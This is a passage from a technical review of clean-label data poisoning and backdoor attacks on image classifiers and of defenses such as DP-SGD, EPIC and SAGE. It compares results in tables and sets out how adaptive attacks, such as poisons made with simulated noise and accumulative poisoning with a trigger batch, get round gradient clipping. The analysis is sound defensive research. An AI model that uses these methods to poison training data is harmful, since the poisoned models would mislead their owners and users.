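On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisons made by feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, and kept the attack success rate at or below 5%. It discarded less than 2% of the training data, so at most about 520 clean images. Unlike clipping and noise, SAGE needs verified poisons, which are hard to get. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisons that kept their labels. An investigation after a successful attack could supply some, but a victim facing a first attack would have none.

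### Results side by side

Yang and colleagues ran DP-SGD, EPIC and several other defenses on the same gradient-matching poisons, so their results are the closest to a controlled comparison. The table combines these results with those of Borgnia and colleagues, whose tables for these attacks give success rates but no accuracy. A bound of 8 or 16 is the limit on the perturbation. Rates are comparable only between rows with the same entry in the left-hand column, because only those rows share a setup. All tests use CIFAR-10 and a 1% poison budget or the benchmark's equivalent.

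| Attack and setup | Defense | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, bound 8, 40 epochs (Yang) | None | 25% | 92.48% |
| Gradient matching, bound 8, 40 epochs (Yang) | DeepKNN | 21% | 91.86% |
| Gradient matching, bound 8, 40 epochs (Yang) | Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.13% |
| Gradient matching, bound 8, 40 epochs (Yang) | Activation clustering | 9% | 84.20% |
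| Gradient matching, bound 8, 40 epochs (Yang) | DP-SGD | 2% | 70.34% |
| Gradient matching, bound 8, 40 epochs (Yang) | Adversarial poisoning, strength 0.25 | 4% | 91.48% |
| Gradient matching, bound 8, 40 epochs (Yang) | Adversarial poisoning, strength 0.5 | 1% | 90.67% |
| Gradient matching, bound 8, 40 epochs (Yang) | EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.7% | 90.92% |
| Gradient matching, bound 8, 200 epochs (Yang) | None | 45% | 94.95% |
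| Gradient matching, bound 8, 200 epochs (Yang) | Spectral signatures | 10% | 92.99% |
| Gradient matching, bound 8, 200 epochs (Yang) | Activation clustering | 11% | 90.88% |
| Gradient matching, bound 8, 200 epochs (Yang) | DP-SGD | 2% | 80.71% |
| Gradient matching, bound 8, 200 epochs (Yang) | EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.3% | 92.50% |
| Gradient matching, bound 16, 40 epochs (Yang) | None | 90% | 92.01% |
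| Gradient matching, bound 16, 40 epochs (Yang) | Adversarial poisoning, strength 0.25 | 35% | 91.21% |
| Gradient matching, bound 16, 40 epochs (Yang) | Adversarial poisoning, strength 0.5 | 10% | 90.58% |
| Gradient matching, bound 16, 40 epochs (Yang) | EPIC, 10% medoids | 10% | 91.15% |
| Gradient matching, bound 16, 40 epochs (Yang) | EPIC, 20% medoids | 0% | 89.07% |
| Gradient matching, bound 16, 40 epochs (Borgnia) | DP-SGD, noise 0.01 | 86.25% | – |
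| Gradient matching, bound 16, 40 epochs (Borgnia) | Four-way mixup | 5% | – |
| Feature collision, retraining (Borgnia) | None | 80% | – |
| Feature collision, retraining (Borgnia) | Mixup or CutMix | 5% | – |
| Feature collision, last layer, no fixed bound (Yang) | None | 40% | 94.68% |
| Feature collision, last layer, no fixed bound (Yang) | EPIC | 0% | 94.81% |
| Bullseye Polytope, last layer, bound 8 (Yang) | None | 86% | 94.69% |
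| Bullseye Polytope, last layer, bound 8 (Yang) | EPIC | 1% | 94.80% |

At a bound of 8, DP-SGD stopped gradient matching about as well as EPIC and adversarial poisoning did, but it reduced accuracy far more. In the 40-epoch runs, accuracy fell by 22 points with DP-SGD and 1.6 with EPIC. In the 200-epoch runs, it fell by 14 and 2.5 points. DP-SGD lost less accuracy in the longer runs, probably because they spend many more epochs at a low learning rate, where the noise from successive steps averages out.

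Attack success rates under the best defenses are too close to rank those defenses. Yang and colleagues used 100 poisoned datasets at a perturbation bound of 8, so the difference between 2% and 4% is two datasets. The perturbation bound matters more. Adversarial poisoning at strength 0.25 looked adequate at a bound of 8, but at a bound of 16 the attack still succeeded 35% of the time. Yang and colleagues do not list a DP-SGD result at a bound of 16, where the attack succeeded 90% of the time against undefended models.

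EPIC also lost accuracy on a harder task. Against Bullseye Polytope in networks trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, it cut the attack's success rate from 40% to 0% over ten cases but lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 57.5%. Adversarial poisoning lowered accuracy to 53.5%, about twice the loss, and took seven hours instead of one.

### Whether the DP-SGD baselines had a fair chance

Yang and colleagues attribute their DP-SGD baseline to Hong and colleagues but do not state its clipping norm or noise level. The running times suggest that it clipped only the batch-averaged gradient. DP-SGD took 16 minutes for 40 epochs, one minute more than ordinary training, and 83 minutes for 200 epochs, five minutes more. Per-example clipping would normally add far more time. The baseline's accuracy of 70.34% is also within about one percentage point of what Geiping and colleagues, whose 40-epoch training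 setup Yang and colleagues used, measured with batch-level clipping and noise of 0.01. The attribution is probably wrong, since Hong and colleagues clipped each example's gradient.

The DP-SGD runs also used more noise than they needed. Chance alone would produce success rates of about 3% at 70% accuracy and 2% at 81%. DP-SGD's success rate was 2% in both runs, no higher than chance, so the poisons seem to have had no remaining effect. A victim looking for a good trade-off between accuracy and protection would lower the noise until the attack began to work again. The comparison included only one setting for DP-SGD, but three each for EPIC and adversarial poisoning.

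Borgnia and colleagues varied the noise in tenfold steps, which skip the range where accuracy falls from above 90% to about 70%. They kept the clipping norm at 1, the batch size at 128 and batch normalization. The recipes that have since made private training more accurate all change the batch size and the normalization, and some also change the clipping norm. Both papers compared DP-SGD with a defense that the researchers had designed themselves, and designers have more reason to tune their own defense than its rivals.

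A fairer baseline could remove DP-SGD's one advantage in these tests, its speed. If per-example clipping made training ten times slower, a 40-epoch run would take about two and a half hours. The slowest version of adversarial poisoning took about as long, and EPIC took 22 minutes or less.

The case for per-example clipping is strongest when retraining an existing model. In Hong, Carlini and Kurakin's test, DP-SGD cut the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 100% to 7% at a perturbation bound of 16, with no loss of accuracy. EPIC cut it from 86% to 1% at a bound of 8, also with no loss of accuracy. The two defenses have not been tested on the same poisons, and DP-SGD faced the stronger attacker because the perturbation bound was larger.

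## Attacks designed to survive clipping and noise

In most of the tests described so far, the attacker designed the poisons for ordinary training. When such poisons fail against clipped and noisy training, the defense may limit what any poison can do, or it may have changed the training just enough that these particular poisons no longer work. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defense.

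Random crops and flips stopped about two thirds of the gradient-matching attacks by Geiping and colleagues until the attacker simulated the crops and flips while making the poisons. A test without that simulation would have made cropping look like a strong defense. The simplest way to adapt to clipping is to add more poisons, which defeated clipping alone in Hong and colleagues' tests on purchase records.

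### What happened to backdoor defenses

Defenses against backdoors often fail once attackers adapt. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) tested five of them and found none that worked against a range of attacks. Some failed when an attack broke an assumption behind their design. ABS looks for a single neuron that can switch on the backdoor by itself, and it failed on a network trained to misbehave only when an image contained both a yellow triangle and a red square. STRIP relies on every image with the trigger getting the same wrong label. When the wrong label depended on the image's true class, STRIP missed 99% of the images with the trigger.

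Veldanda and Garg also found that a defense can fail even without a clever attack. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, had worked against a backdoor triggered by sunglasses, but it failed against the same backdoor when the attacker trained the network with different settings. They therefore recommend that researchers vary the attacker's settings as well as the defender's, and make a reasonable attempt to anticipate attacks on their own defense.

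Their attacker trains the network and hands it to the victim, and so has far more control than a clean-label attacker. None of the five defenses clips gradients or adds noise to them. Yang and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper to support the claim that an attacker can defeat robust training methods, including gradient shaping, by modifying gradient signals while making the poisons. The claim may be true, but the paper doesn't support it because it contains no such attack.

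The comparison by Yang and colleagues doesn't settle the question either. Their threat model assumes the attacker knows the defense, but they tested gradient matching on 100 poisoned datasets that the attack's designers had already published. The 2% attack success rate under DP-SGD and the low rates under EPIC, their own defense, therefore apply to an attacker who did not prepare for either defense. They argue that defeating EPIC would require effective poisons whose gradients form clusters, and that making these would take a great deal of computation, but they did not try it.

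### Simulating noise while making the poisons

Geiping and colleagues tested a gradient-matching attack that prepares for noise. The attacker clips the poison gradient and adds random noise to it before comparing it with the target's gradient. The noise is new for each comparison, so the poisons cannot adjust to one particular draw. The images keep their correct labels and stay within the same perturbation bound, so this is a clean-label attack.

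Geiping and colleagues call the method naive and "a good baseline counter-attack". They show its results at each noise level only in a plot and do not state how much of the lost attack success it restores.

A short calculation shows what the simulated noise changes. Let $s$ be the poison gradient after clipping, $\gamma$ its angle to the target's gradient, and $\rho$ the length of the noise. The noise has no preferred direction, so on average it adds nothing along the target's gradient, but it makes the whole vector longer. The expected cosine similarity is therefore about

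$$\frac{\|s\|\cos\gamma}{\sqrt{\|s\|^2+\rho^2}}.$$

Without noise, this equals $\cos\gamma$, so the length of the poison gradient doesn't matter. If the noise has length 3.3, the value is $0.29\cos\gamma$ for a poison gradient of length 1 and only $0.03\cos\gamma$ for one of length 0.1. A prepared attacker therefore has a reason to make the poison gradients longer, up to the clipping norm. The ordinary objective gives no such reason.

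The attack assumes that the attacker knows the noise level, which is more than Geiping and colleagues' attacker usually knows about the victim's training. But the exact level may matter little when the noise is strong. If $\rho$ is much larger than $\|s\|$, the expression is close to $\|s\|\cos\gamma/\rho$, so a wrong guess at $\rho$ multiplies every score by the same factor and the same poisons still score best. The scale of the scores also has little effect on the image updates, because the attack uses only the sign of each change.

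The simulation probably understates the noise. The attacker adds noise to the gradient of the poisons alone, whereas the victim adds it to the average over a batch in which about 1% of images are poisons. The same amount of noise is therefore about 100 times larger relative to the poisons in the victim's training than in the simulation. At low noise levels, this would lead the attacker to give too little weight to the length of the poison gradients, so an attacker who accounts for it might do better.

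Geiping and colleagues clipped only the average gradient of each batch when training the victim model. Poisons made for that kind of training might work less well against DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient, and poisons made for DP-SGD might look different.

### Backdoors with softer labels or tampered code

Two backdoor papers tested attacks against Hong and colleagues' gradient shaping. In *HaS-Nets* (2020), the attacker gives images that contain the trigger a softened label, which puts only part of the weight on the attacker's class. This makes the error on each such image smaller, and therefore its gradient too. On FashionMNIST, with a small fully connected network, a clipping norm of 4 and a noise setting of 0.01, this attack succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 10–20% for ordinary backdoors.

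*HaS-Nets* suggests that the smaller gradients survive clipping. This cannot be the full explanation, because clipping shortens only gradients longer than $C$, and it shortens them to length $C$. In a single step, a softened label therefore never gives a poison more influence than an ordinary label would. The softened labels may conflict less with what the network learns from clean images. On a convolutional network, the ordinary backdoor did better than the softened one, so the advantage may be specific to the small network. Neither version is clean-label, because the attacker changes the labels, and both need a trigger at test time.

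*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes an attacker who tampers with the code that computes the loss. Every batch then contributes to the backdoor, so there is no small group of unusual examples for clipping to limit. The backdoor worked 99% of the time under gradient shaping, with no loss of accuracy on the main task, but the defense was relatively effective against poisoning 1% of the training data. A clean-label attacker cannot change the victim's code, so the result mainly confirms that clipping depends on poisoned examples being a minority.

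### ClipBKD, an attack built to measure privacy

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, designed a poisoning attack that accounts for clipping in order to measure privacy. A privacy guarantee is an upper limit on one example's influence. A poisoning attack can supply a lower limit on that influence, because if a few poisons visibly change the models that training produces, the privacy cannot be better than a certain level.

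The audit trains 500 models on clean data and 500 on data that contains $k$ poisons. A test then tries to recognize the poisoned models. If it flags a share $p_1$ of the poisoned models and $p_0$ of the clean ones, the estimate is

$$\varepsilon_{LB} = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0},$$

after an allowance for chance that makes the result valid with 99% confidence. With 500 models on each side, the largest possible value is 4.54, and only a single poison that the test recognizes every time can reach it. A value of 0.11 from one poison would mean that the test flags poisoned models only about 12% more often than clean ones.

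With clipping and no noise, an ordinary backdoor revealed a privacy loss (ε) of at most 0.11 on FashionMNIST. Training without noise has no privacy guarantee, so the true ε has no upper limit, and clipping alone must have made the backdoor hard to detect. Jagielski and colleagues explain this using logistic regression, where ordinary backdoors lengthen a gradient by making the model's error large. Without clipping, doubling the error halves the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs, but clipping cancels this benefit.

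The ClipBKD attack pushes the model in a direction in which clean data hardly vary, so even a small push stands out and the attack doesn't need long gradients. It chooses a poison input $x_p$ that minimizes the variance of $x_p \cdot x$ over clean inputs $x$.

Suppose that random differences between training runs move a model by a typical distance of 1 in one direction and 0.05 in another. A poison that moves it by 0.2 would be lost in the first direction and would exceed the normal variation fourfold in the second. Clean data also resist the poison less in such directions. Jagielski and colleagues derive this for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large parameters. If a poison of length 1 changes its label by 1, the parameters move by

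$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda+s},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $s$ is the sum of the squared clean inputs along the poison's direction. With $\lambda = 1$, the move is 0.001 if $s$ is 1,000 and 0.5 if $s$ is zero.

The table gives the measured bounds for a two-layer network that distinguishes T-shirts from trousers. Each cell lists the results for clipping norms of 0.5, 1 and 2. "Fixed start" means every run began from the same parameters, and "random start" means the usual random initialization.

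| Noise multiplier | Guaranteed $\varepsilon$ | Measured bound, fixed start | Measured bound, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.02 | 1 | 0.13 / 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.06 / 0.12 / 0.09 |
| 1.55 | 4 | 0.89 / 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.08 / 0.20 / 0.54 |
| 0.73 | 16 | 2.15 / 2.16 / 2.43 | 0.13 / 0.27 / 0.72 |
| 0 | None | 4.54 / 4.54 / 4.54 | 0.10 / 0.42 / 0.79 |

With a fixed start, the clipping norm makes little difference, consistent with the earlier calculation in which $C$ drops out. With a random start, the differences between starting parameters don't shrink with $C$, so a tighter clipping norm hides the poison better. At $C = 0.5$ without noise, the bound is 0.10, no better than the limit that Jagielski and colleagues give for the ordinary backdoor.

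Clipping can therefore blunt even an attack designed for it, as long as training has some randomness that clipping doesn't reduce. This protection may not last through long training. The Purchase-100 models trained for 100 epochs instead of 24, with a higher learning rate and a penalty on large parameters. Without noise and with random starting parameters, their bounds were 1.52, 3.08 and 4.52 for the same clipping norms. The starting parameters probably mattered less by the end of training.

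All the FashionMNIST models had a training accuracy of 96–98%, so the protection reduced accuracy only slightly, but separating T-shirts from trousers is an easy task.

ClipBKD is not a clean-label attack. The attacker computes the poisoned input instead of slightly altering a real image, and labels it with the class the model considers least likely. The input looks nothing like that class. The attacker inserts up to eight identical copies, which a search for duplicates would find. For networks with a frozen, pre-trained part, Jagielski and colleagues search for an image whose features lie along directions in which the data vary little, but the only constraint on the image is that its pixel values are valid.

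The auditor's aim also differs from a targeted attacker's. The auditor only needs to detect that the model has changed, and a detectable change may not alter any prediction that matters. ClipBKD can also use whichever direction is easiest, while a targeted attacker has to move the model toward the wrong label for one particular image, possibly in a direction where clean data vary a great deal. An attacker who can choose among many targets could look for one whose gradient lies in a direction where clean data vary little, but Jagielski and colleagues did not study targeted misclassification.

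### Contributions that add up over time

Clipping limits each contribution but not their sum, which grows with every training step. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) used this in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* to attack systems that keep training on new data as they arrive.

In one attack, the attacker sees the current model before each update and wants to destroy its accuracy on all inputs without alerting a monitor that watches for gradual decline. The attacker first causes many small updates that leave accuracy almost unchanged but make the model so fragile that one further batch, called the trigger batch, destroys its accuracy.

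The fragility comes from the direction of the gradients. If $g$ is the gradient of the trigger batch and $\mathcal{L}_{val}$ is the loss on held-out data, then a training step changes that loss approximately as follows:

$$\mathcal{L}_{val}(\theta-\eta g) \approx \mathcal{L}_{val}(\theta) - \eta\,\langle \nabla\mathcal{L}_{val}(\theta),\, g\rangle.$$

Normally $g$ and $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{val}$ point in similar directions, so the step lowers the loss. In the preparatory phase, the attacker moves the model to a place where they point in opposite directions, so training on even a batch of ordinary images raises the loss. Clipping $g$ limits the length of the step but not the length of $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{val}$. If $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{val}$ has length 50 and points opposite to $g$, a step of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 5.

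Pang and colleagues tested clipping in simulated federated learning by clipping each participant's gradient before summing them. The model was an 18-layer ResNet with about 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the preparatory phase lasted 1,000 steps. The table shows accuracy after the trigger batch.

| Attack | No clipping | Clipping norm 10 | Clipping norm 1 | Clipping norm 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
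| One poisoned batch, strongest version | 10.2% | 72.1% | 83.1% | 83.7% |
| Preparation, then a clean batch, moderate version | 21.7% | 27.7% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| Preparation, then a clean batch, strongest version | 11.2% | 21.2% | 61.9% | 76.6% |

A clipping norm of 1 completely stopped the single poisoned batch, but the prepared attack still reduced accuracy to 62–70%. A norm of 0.1 prevented most of the damage. Pang and colleagues also found that clipping slows the model's learning, which is a drawback of such a tight norm.

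This version of the attack changes the gradients, so it is not clean-label data poisoning. Pang and colleagues also tested a version for online learning in which the attacker alters only the images, by at most 8, 16 or 25.5 per pixel, and not the labels. Each image alone would qualify as a clean-label poison. When the bound was 16 and the attacker also refined the trigger batch, that batch lowered accuracy from about 80% to 71%. But the attacker altered every image in the preparatory batches, tailored them to the model's current state, and did not aim at a particular target. The clipping experiments did not cover this image-only version.

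The effects of gradient-matching poisons also add up during training, but the attacker has to finish the images before training starts and cannot adjust them as the model changes.

### What a fair adaptive test would need

The table compares these attacks on three features that a test of clean-label poisons against DP-SGD would have to combine.

| Attack | Correct labels and small image changes | One chosen target | Victim clips each example |
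|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching with simulated noise | Yes | Yes | No |
| Softened-label backdoor | No | No | Probably |
| Tampered loss code | No | No | Yes |
| ClipBKD | No | No | Yes |
| Accumulative poisoning, federated | No | No | No, each participant |
| Accumulative poisoning, online | Yes | No | No clipping |

No attack in the table has all three. The noise-aware attack by Geiping and colleagues comes closest, and a fair test could start from it. The attacker would know the clipping norm, noise multiplier, batch size and network, and would simulate per-example clipping while making the poisons. The attacker should also make the poisons on a network trained with the defense, because a network trained with DP-SGD has different parameters from an ordinary one, which changes the target's gradient. Geiping and colleagues describe adding clipping and noise to the poison gradient but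 mention no change to the network used to make the poisons.

A low success rate after a short optimization could reflect a weak attack. When Geiping and colleagues cut the optimization of the poisons from 250 steps to 50, the success rate against an undefended network fell from 91% to 40%. Simulated noise makes each step less informative, so an attack on a network trained with noise probably needs more steps, or several draws of noise per step.

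The best objective may also depend on the defense. Against ordinary networks, attacks did worse when they matched the length of the target's gradient as well as its direction. They also did worse with a loss borrowed from adversarial examples, which succeeded 78% of the time. Either change might help once clipping and noise make the gradient's length matter. An attacker who knows about the defense can always use the ordinary poisons instead, so a fair test would report the better of the two results. When designing an attack for a defense appears to make it worse, as it did against CutMix in Borgnia and colleagues' experiments, the usual causes are a weak optimization or too few cases.

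Tests should also vary the poison budget. Against an undefended victim, budgets of 1%, 4% and 6% gave similar success rates of 90%, 95% and 90%. Clipping limits each poison's influence, so extra poisons could matter much more against a defended victim, and testing only at 1% would not show this.

Mislabeled copies of the target would be a useful reference point and need no optimization. Gradient matching tries to imitate such copies, so the number needed to flip a defended model's prediction roughly indicates how many well-aligned poisons an attacker would need. If 500 copies failed, clean-label poisons at a 1% budget would very likely fail too. If five succeeded, the victim's safety would depend on how much less effective real poisons are than mislabeled copies. The comparison would also help show whether an attack failed because of the defense or because the attacker guessed wrong about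 the victim's training, since mislabeled copies don't depend on that guess.

An attack should count as successful when the model gives the target the attacker's label, and defended models trained on clean data would show how often this happens by accident. If an attack fails in all of 20 independent cases, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%. After 100 failures, the limit is 3%. Geiping and colleagues encourage later researchers to draw new cases, so that nobody fits an attack to the cases used to judge it. The victim's $C$ and $\sigma$ should also be chosen on separate cases, but Hong and colleagues chose them from tests on the same targets.

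Such a test takes a lot of computation but is feasible. Making 500 poisons with 250 steps and eight starting points takes a million poison gradients, the same number as in 20 epochs of CIFAR-10 training, although each one takes more computation than an ordinary gradient. Training the victims takes longer. If a 40-epoch run with per-example clipping lasts two and a half hours, 100 cases at one setting take about 10 days on a single graphics card. A grid of three clipping norms and three noise levels would take about three months on one card, or 12 days on eight.
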